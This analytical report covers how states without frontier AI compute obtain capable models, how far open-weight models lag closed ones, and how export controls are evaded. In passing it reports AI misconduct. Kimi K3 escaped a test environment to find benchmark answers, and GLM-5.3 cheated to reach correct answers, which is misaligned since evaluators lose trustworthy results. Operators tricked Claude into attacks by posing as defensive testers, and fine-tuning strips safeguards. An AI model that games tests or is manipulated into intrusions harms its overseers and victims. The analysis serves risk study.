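# How states without frontier AI compute affect catastrophic risk

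## Which states lack frontier compute, and what can they still do?

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. Every other state pays to use those models, uses published models, or builds weaker ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about ninety per cent, and therefore divides the world into "producer states" and "dependent states".

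A state that depends on others for AI can still do harm with it. Its army can install a borrowed model in a command post, and its weapons laboratory can consult one. Such uses raise concern about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass deaths or worse, for example from nuclear war, a pandemic, a crippling cyberattack or a loss of human control over AI.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them to text. To train the model, the developer has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The developer pays for this training once. Running the finished model on new text leaves the weights unchanged and costs very little each time. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, to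 fit it to a task or change its behaviour. Developers also use it to build safeguards, for example by training the model to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent. They usually add filters that screen questions and answers, but these run on the developer's servers and are not included in a copy of the weights.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them so that anyone can download, alter and run the model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" to "open source" because most such releases leave out the training data and much of the code. The weights matter more than either of these for what a state can do with a model.

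### Which states belong to the class

Frontier compute here means enough computing power, under one developer's control, to train a model that matches the most capable in the world. A state lacks frontier compute if it hosts no developer of frontier models. A country with many data centres may still lack frontier compute, because the definition depends on who controls the machines and what they can train.

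Researchers call many of these states "AI middle powers". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how others deploy models. Earlier writers reserved the label for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped that condition because it would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules in the paper's sample.

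The test for middle-power status uses the compute threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). A jurisdiction passes if, according to published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a model at or above that threshold by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are the boundary cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below the threshold.

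The threshold of 10²⁶ operations now looks doubtful. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, disclosed on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer operations than that. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the statement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the count covers the later stages of training as well as the first, though a reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. A company could evidently reach the frontier while staying under the threshold, and a test based on compute alone would put its home country in the wrong class. France and Canada count as states without frontier compute because neither Mistral nor Cohere has matched the leading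 models. That is a judgement about ability, and one release could change it.

Britain is hard to classify for a different reason: Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, so a literal reading of the test would exclude Britain. Schwab and colleagues still include it in their sample, which is justified because an American company owns the laboratory, supplies its computing power and decides what it releases. British ministers have more access to frontier researchers than Italian or South Korean ministers do, but they could not direct the company's computing power to a British project.

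Gulf states host advanced computing capacity that they do not control. Under a plan announced in 2025, the Emirati company G42 builds the Stargate UAE data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The campus's advanced chips need American export licences, so the US government keeps some influence over computing capacity in the UAE.

Hardly anyone calls Russia, Iran or North Korea a middle power. The term has an older diplomatic sense, and Schwab and colleagues note that scholars who use it look at how a state behaves in multilateral institutions and how it describes itself. None of the three countries is in Schwab and colleagues' sample. But like France and India, none of them hosts a developer of frontier models, which is the criterion that matters for access to AI. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a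 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russia's own AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders, and that Russia builds applications on Western and Chinese open-weight models instead of training large ones from scratch.

Unlike the others, these three are sanctioned states, which other governments bar from buying advanced chips or using leading AI services. An American rule of January 2025 made the difference explicit. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that it gave eighteen close allies preferential access, shut out countries under arms embargoes almost entirely, and capped the computing power that everybody else could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

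A study of catastrophic risk should include sanctioned states, even though a study of regulation could conveniently leave them out. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states lack frontier compute: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

### What computing power limits

Russia makes a good worked example because it has published a target. Its strategy foresees an increase in national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflop to 1 exaflop by 2030. One exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second. Large training runs typically achieve something like 40 per cent of their machines' theoretical speed, so a run at the Californian threshold would take

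10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁸ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about eight years. At the starting figure of 0.073 exaflop it would take more than a century.

The eight-year estimate assumes that the Russian target refers to 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, but CSIS doesn't specify the precision. Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster. Rankings of scientific supercomputers use 64-bit numbers, which Nvidia's H100 chip processes roughly fifteen times more slowly than 16-bit ones. If the Russian planners meant a 64-bit exaflop, built from similar chips, the same machines could finish the run in about six months. In another respect the estimate is too optimistic, because it treats all the country's large computers as if they stood in one hall and worked on a single job, and no country runs its computers that way. The frontier will presumably also have moved by 2030.

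Training a good model below the frontier takes far less. In November 2026 a university in Abu Dhabi published K2-Horizon, a family of models that it had trained from scratch. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate the cost of the largest. It has about 375 billion parameters but is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a fraction of the weights for any one token, in this case about 23.6 billion. It learned from about 17 trillion tokens before the final stages of training. A standard rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

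6 × 23.6 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations,

a fortieth of the Californian line. One exaflop of 16-bit capacity at 40 per cent utilisation would get through that in about 70 days. By the K2 Team's own measurements, the model ranks first or second on most coding and agentic tests (tests of multi-step work with software tools) against four other open-weight models from around the same time, though it lags on expert-level science.

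South Korea is doing something similar with public backing. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model from the government's "Sovereign AI foundation model" project. States in this class can therefore train large models, but at present they cannot keep up as the leaders' models improve.

Running a model makes quite different demands. The main one is memory, because the chips must hold all the weights at once. Take Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released with open weights in late July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Operators often store weights at 4 bits per parameter, accepting some loss of accuracy. At that setting Kimi K3 fills

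2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes.

AI servers commonly hold eight chips. Two such servers with Nvidia's H200 chip, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, have about 2.26 terabytes in total, which is enough for the weights and the text being processed. Sixteen older 80-gigabyte chips have 1.28 terabytes, which is just short of enough, so the operator needs a third server. The largest K2-Horizon model is easier to fit because it takes up 758 gigabytes at full precision and about a quarter of that at 4 bits.

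Training a model takes far more computing power than running one. Sixteen H200 chips can hold Kimi K3, but at 40 per cent utilisation they would need about five hundred years to carry out 10²⁶ training operations. Export controls that keep a country from assembling tens of thousands of chips may therefore do little to stop it from running a model that somebody else trained.

Computing power still limits how much a state can use a model. Two servers can support a planning staff or a laboratory, but not a whole civil service or thousands of copies of the model searching for software flaws around the clock. A state with few chips therefore remains at a disadvantage in tasks that depend on scale, even if it has the same model weights as everyone else.

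### Four routes to a capable model

A state that cannot train a frontier model has four ways to get a capable one. They differ in cost and quality, but the important difference for catastrophic risk is who can see what the state does and who can stop it.

Customers who **rent access** send questions over the internet to a model running on the developer's machines. This is normally the only way to use the best models. The developer can read the traffic, refuse requests and close accounts. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a case from September 2025 in which Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. China is a producer state, but the case gives an idea of what a supplier can observe. It also shows that a supplier can detect misuse late, since a few of the intrusions succeeded. The operators had persuaded the model that it was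 doing defensive security testing.

The developer's government can cut off foreign customers altogether, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. A state can also rent chips from a cloud company and run an open-weight model on them. The cloud company can switch the machines off, but it will not usually know what the state asks the model.

**Downloading and self-hosting.** Self-hosting means running a model on one's own machines. Once a user has downloaded the weights, the developer can't monitor or stop their use. Özcan and colleagues write that such models come with "no undo button", since anyone can copy and redistribute the files indefinitely. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. An outside government can try to keep chips from the user beforehand or press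 developers to withhold the next model, but it can't recall the current one without espionage or sabotage.

Much of the supply of open-weight models is Chinese. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository. The supply's quality depends on the capability lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to reach a level of ability after a closed model does.

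A state can **fine-tune** published weights by training them further on its own language, laws or military manuals. Most governments that disclose how they build their national models do this at least in part. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) counts fifty government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China, using an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Of the forty that disclose their method, seventeen start from scratch, nineteen build on an existing open-weight model, and four do both. Meta's Llama was the most common base up to the end of 2025. Ukraine chose Google's Gemma for its national model, and its acting digital minister explains in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer".

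Fine-tuning takes relatively little compute. The K2 Team fine-tuned its largest model on about 330 billion tokens, which is a very large amount for fine-tuning, yet by the same rule of thumb this took only about 2 per cent as many operations as the earlier training. Even 0.073 exaflop of computing power could do it in under three weeks.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues stress that a user can do this deliberately at little cost, and that a well-meaning user can do it by accident, often without standard tests detecting the change. If the state fine-tunes through a developer's paid service, the developer can inspect the training data, but if it uses its own machines, no outsider can see what it taught the model to do or to stop refusing.

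In **distillation**, one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one and acquires some of its abilities. The Tony Blair Institute treats it mainly as a way to compress large models into small ones, which is useful for an army that wants software to run on a laptop or a drone. A state can also use distillation to copy abilities from a closed model, by renting access, collecting a great many answers and training its own model on them. The developer can notice the unusual volume and block the accounts, but it cannot take back the answers already collected or the abilities the state's model has already learned. If the state distills from an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer has no traffic to monitor.

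States often combine these routes or move between them. In September 2025 the Emirates released K2-Think, which was built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and fourteen months later they released K2-Horizon, which was trained from scratch. Of the fifty projects Chavez counts, forty-three have released their weights in some open form or announced that they will, so states without frontier compute are becoming suppliers of open-weight models as well as users.

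### How these states could affect catastrophic risk

States without frontier compute affect catastrophic risk most directly through their armed forces, which can build a model into a decision-support system. This is software that sorts information or recommends actions to a commander, who formally decides. A wrong recommendation about a supply route causes delays or deaths, but a wrong one about an incoming missile could kill far more people if the state has nuclear weapons.

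In weapons development, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's chance of causing a harm over their chance without it. A government with trained biologists and its own laboratories may learn less from a model than an amateur would, but it is far better able to use what it learns, so it is not obvious which gains more.

Influence operations, meaning covert campaigns to sway opinion, rarely kill anyone by themselves. If they contribute to catastrophe, they probably do so by making another crisis worse. For example, a forged recording could circulate during a nuclear crisis, or a campaign could discourage vaccination during an epidemic.

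These states can also affect catastrophic risk through international rules, and their influence could lower the risk or raise it. They cannot license or tax the companies that build frontier models, as Schwab and colleagues point out, but they buy the products and take part in the negotiations. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, lists critical minerals, cheap energy and large markets among their possible sources of bargaining power.

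These states may not use their bargaining power to reduce catastrophic risk. The memo finds that their debates about AI sovereignty are mostly about dependence on foreign suppliers and rarely focus on shared catastrophic threats. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was alarm at an American "kill switch", although the episode had also drawn attention to what the model could do if misused. A government worried about losing access has good reason to press for more open-weight releases. Those would protect it from another cut-off, but they would also free every state that hosts the models itself from oversight.

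## How far behind the frontier are the models they can get?

Researchers who measured the gap in 2026 mostly put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide largely because the researchers used different tests. A state that hosts its own models can use the lag to estimate roughly when an ability that now exists only on an American developer's servers will be available in a model that anyone can download.

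### The models and their makers

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. One of them, Moonshot AI, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, in which the developer sets tasks in hundreds of domains and reinforces the attempts that succeed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on its Intelligence Index. At the time, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53.

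Z.ai, a Beijing company founded as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. GLM-5.3 followed in August and is notable mainly for its skill at hacking. DeepSeek, the third big Chinese publisher, released V4 Pro in April and has since added V4.1-Flash.

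A government that distrusts Chinese software can use Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. Ergo is the strongest American open-weight model, but *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it about three months behind the best Chinese one.

Few developers outside the United States and China still compete at the open-weight frontier. The timeline of key open-weight releases in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) includes two Mistral models from 2023, but every later entry, up to August 2026, comes from an American or Chinese company. Mistral still publishes large models, such as the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 of December 2025, and customers can run them on their own premises with a European supplier's support. A Swiss public consortium went further, releasing the data and training code along with the weights of a national model it trained on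 public supercomputers, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). K2-Horizon from Abu Dhabi is another option. These developers chiefly offer a foreign ministry independence from Washington and Beijing, though their models are usually somewhat less capable.

### How researchers measure the lag

Raschka uses the simplest method. He counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. Ergo was 175 days behind at release, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

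The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the observed results, so models that took different tests can share one scale. Epoch's version also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. In May 2026 Epoch reported that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points. That is about the distance from GPT-5 (150) to GPT-5.5 (158).

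Individual scores on this index are quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that interval is below the score of GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and the top is level with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Errors in different models' scores are probably correlated, so the uncertainty about the gap should be smaller than this interval suggests, but a difference of a month or so between two estimates of the gap means little.

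CAISI applied the same kind of model to DeepSeek V4 Pro and found a lag of about eight months. On its scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task where V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

An analysis of 17 benchmarks from around May 2026 set score thresholds on each one, usually five percentage points apart, instead of using a combined index. It measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open-weight model did. Across about 110 such intervals, open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose tasks are not freely available.

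Mozilla finds that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by how long a task they can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If a closed model can manage twelve hours of work, the open-weight model can manage about seven.

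Two groups have separately measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of Epoch's index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them.

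### Why the figures differ

Open-weight models look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched closed models that were about two months old, whereas CAISI used a set of tests it had fixed in advance and estimated a gap of eight months. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 44 and 78. Answers to public tests can leak into training data, and developers can also train models on very similar tasks. Some public tests have also become too easy to show a difference between models. Both models scored above 90 per cent on all three mathematics benchmarks that CAISI used.

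Models sometimes reach correct answers by breaking a test's rules, and a tester who misses this will underestimate how far they lag behind the frontier. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular caught GLM-5.3 doing this. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Other errors make the lag look larger than it is. An outside company may host an open-weight model badly, which lowers its scores, and AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up to them.

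The choice of tasks matters at least as much. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, puts Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers have concentrated on these kinds of task. The 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 included none on cyber, biology or chemistry, the subjects that matter most for catastrophic risk.

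A single index can be misleading. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and projected that the gap would close around 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this result because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index from the same firm.

All these figures leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 but didn't sell a model of that class to the public until Fable 5 in June. scaling01 estimates that the two have almost the same general ability (161 and 160 points on Epoch's scale). Counting from Fable 5, Ergo was 175 days behind at release, but counting from Mythos Preview it was 238 days behind. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview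 on 24 February, and counting from then would make the lag 280 days. The 175-day figure is relevant to a state comparing what it can get with what other customers can get, while the 280-day figure is more relevant if the state is worried about what the leading laboratories can already do.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI put it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. But Epoch's general figure rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had widened since January 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) does find a strong trend toward faster catch-up. It divides recent history into three eras and finds that open-weight models match the first leading closed model of each era in about half the time it took in the previous one. They took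 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. But by the time an open-weight model has matched the first model of an era, closed developers have usually released better ones, so this catch-up time can fall while the lag behind the current leader stays the same.

### What distillation contributes

To distil a closed model, a developer first writes or collects a large number of prompts that call for the ability it wants, such as repairing faulty programs. It sends these to the stronger model, called the teacher, and stores the answers. It then discards the bad ones, for instance by running each repaired program to see whether it works. Finally it fine-tunes its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token. For each token the training reduces

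−log p(token | prompt and preceding tokens),

where p is the probability the student gives to the token that the teacher actually wrote. Over many examples the student comes to solve similar problems in a similar way.

A developer that holds the teacher's weights can do better by training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token it outputs. Customers of a closed model normally see only the text, and often just a summary of the reasoning behind it. They can still have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and reinforce those with high grades, which scaling01 also counts as distillation.

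OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In September 2025, during the peer review of its R1 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples copied from those models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained text those models had generated. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

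If each exchange held 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, 16 million exchanges would total 80 billion tokens. That is less than half a per cent of the text in K2-Horizon's main training run, but about a quarter of the text its developers used for fine-tuning. So distillation on this scale could not replace the expensive early training, but it could make a real difference to the later stages, where a model learns to write code and use tools.

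How much of the gap distillation closes is unknown. scaling01 notes that Chinese laboratories have made faster measured progress than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute, and suggests distillation as one possible reason. But repeating a known method is also easier than discovering it, and the Chinese laboratories may have trained harder for the benchmarks. Separating these causes would require training the same model with and without distillation.

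Hacking ability offers some indirect evidence of how much open-weight models depend on distillation. Kimi K3 did well at coding but poorly at building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. This could be because closed models refuse many requests for exploits and so provide few examples to copy. But open-weight models improved at this work within weeks, which they should not have done if a lack of examples were the main constraint. GLM-5.3 had strong exploit-building skills by August, even though the general public never had access to Mythos Preview. Z.ai may have learned something from other closed models, but it probably developed much of this ability itself.

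### One ability, followed from April 2026

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Adding each measured lag to 7 April 2026, the day Mythos Preview was announced, gives a predicted date for the first open-weight model with the same ability.

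| Measurement | Lag | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | June 2026 |
| Epoch AI, general index | 4 months | August 2026 |
| 17 benchmarks, public | 4–6 months | August–October 2026 |
| AISI, cyber tests | 4–7 months | August–November 2026 |
| Barry, cyber index | 6–7 months | October–November 2026 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | December 2026 |
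| 17 benchmarks, private | 8–10 months | December 2026–February 2027 |

The June date was clearly too early. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and scores how far it gets towards taking control. CAISI's results were 57 per cent for Mythos Preview and 21 per cent for GLM-5.2. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported a score of 32 per cent for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

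The ability arrived with GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues write that the model, like Mythos Preview, has strong capabilities for building complete exploits autonomously. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in publicizing the danger of its rival's product, but others found much the same. In an October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding a flaw from scratch, because a published fix shows where the flaw is, but the result is still a complete exploit.

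April to August is a little over four months, which fits the general index and the short end of AISI's range. Matching Mythos Preview is a stricter test. If Barry's six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release, they give January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview was announced, so GLM-5.3 would still be below its level. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's own exploit test, up from 33 per cent for Kimi K3, but Constantin reports that Moonshot still places it behind the best closed models. None of these results shows an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview at exploits, eight months after its announcement. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict how soon open-weight models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview.

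Moonshot says it removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before the release. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the same tasks, so the cuts lowered the score by less than ten points. A state with its own specialists could try to recover the difference by fine-tuning.

Open-weight models caught up in general ability a little sooner than expected. scaling01 had forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on Epoch's scale in late December 2026, with a 90 per cent range starting on 7 November. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and by Raschka's measure the model had already passed Fable 5, which is nearly equal to Mythos Preview. However, Raschka uses an Artificial Analysis index, and that firm's scores have tended to favour Chinese models.

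### From published weights to a working system

Once a model's weights are available, a ministry still needs enough servers, engineers to run the model on them, and software that connects the model to its files and tools before it can use the model's abilities. It also has to test the result and train its staff. Each of these can take longer than the capability lag. If a ministry needed nine months to put GLM-5.3 to good use, it would be working in May 2027 with an ability that a closed model had shown in April 2026.

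For a competent technical team, the delay is far shorter. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Willison (2026) noted that seven companies were already offering the model on the marketplace OpenRouter. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own cloud servers and completed a broad assessment about three weeks after the release. The costs are also modest. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

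Good results still require some skill. CAISI had to use a special prompt from Z.ai in its mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could outscore Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it. A state that hosts its own model has to build or adapt such software itself. If it has very few chips, it must also choose a smaller model, which adds to the lag. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

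Much of this delay happens only once. Once a ministry has servers, software and trained staff, it can install a newer model by replacing the weights and repeating its tests. The delay also varies widely within a government. A tax office may need years to adopt a model, but a military hacking unit with its own servers and programmers could be using it within days.

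## Can suppliers cut them off, and how are sanctions evaded?

A military hacking unit can install a new model within days only if it already has servers and somebody has published the weights. Suppliers and their governments can restrict access to both. They can also intervene when a cloud company rents out chips, when a developer hosts a model for customers, and when the model answers those customers. Most existing controls are American and aimed at China, but they also affect states without frontier compute, because Chinese companies supply most of the best open-weight models and some of the rules apply to these states directly.

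### Chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which foreign buyers need a licence for advanced AI chips. Since 19 November 2026, buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand have needed one because BIS sees a risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an exemption for qualifying users headquartered in the United States. A qualifying American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one. This will probably leave more of the computing power in these five countries under American control.

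Sanctioned states have to buy through intermediaries, and for small chips this clearly works. CSIS identified 705 AI-relevant parts recovered from Russian drones, including drones that can navigate or pick targets without an operator. Companies headquartered in the United States accounted for 69 per cent of the memory, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 per cent of all the parts. Most of the parts are ordinary electronics with civilian uses, so a distributor in a third country can buy them without attracting attention.

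The count shows whose products reach Russia, but not how they get there. An American company may have had a part made in Asia and sold it to a wholesaler, who sold it on to someone else. These parts are also limited evidence about data centres, because a processor that fits in a drone can run a small image-recognition model but can't hold a model like Kimi K3.

Russia also appears to have imported larger chips. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, from trade records, that the Indian drug company Shreya Life Sciences had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. That type of server holds eight AI chips, so the shipments would have contained nearly 9,000. If they were all Nvidia H100s, their combined 16-bit speed would be about 8.8 exaflops, almost nine times Russia's official target for 2030 (if that target also refers to 16-bit numbers).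 A large training run would need the servers connected into a single cluster, and it is far from clear that anyone has done this. Running published models is easier, because small groups of servers can work separately. At three servers per copy, 1,111 servers could hold about 370 copies of Kimi K3.

Chinese developers use the same kind of channel. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) write in Just Security (2026) that these developers build their models with smuggled American-designed chips, overseas data centres and distillation. This smuggling eventually benefits other states, since anyone can download a model that a Chinese company trained on smuggled chips and then published.

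### Rented computing

For years, American export law did not cover renting computing power, because the customer never takes possession of the chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the exemption to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a data centre in Southeast Asia.

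Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The *New York Times* reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). It is not clear that any of this was illegal at the time. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

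The November rule narrows the exemption. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

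"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For 16-bit numbers the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second,

or 0.75 exaflop. About 760 H100 chips provide that much. At 40 per cent utilisation they would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only about three months to train a model like the largest K2-Horizon. The sixteen H200 chips that can hold Kimi K3 come to about 2 per cent of the threshold.

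So the rule could seriously hamper a Chinese company that trains frontier models, but it would not affect a Russian or Iranian company that rents two servers to run a published model. Other sanctions might. The US Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, though a provider outside the United States may take the risk. A larger customer could try to stay under the threshold by spreading its work over several data centres. BIS partly addresses this by adding up the capacity of linked sites that share work. It would have more trouble with a customer that hides its ownership, because the requirement depends on what the exporter knows.

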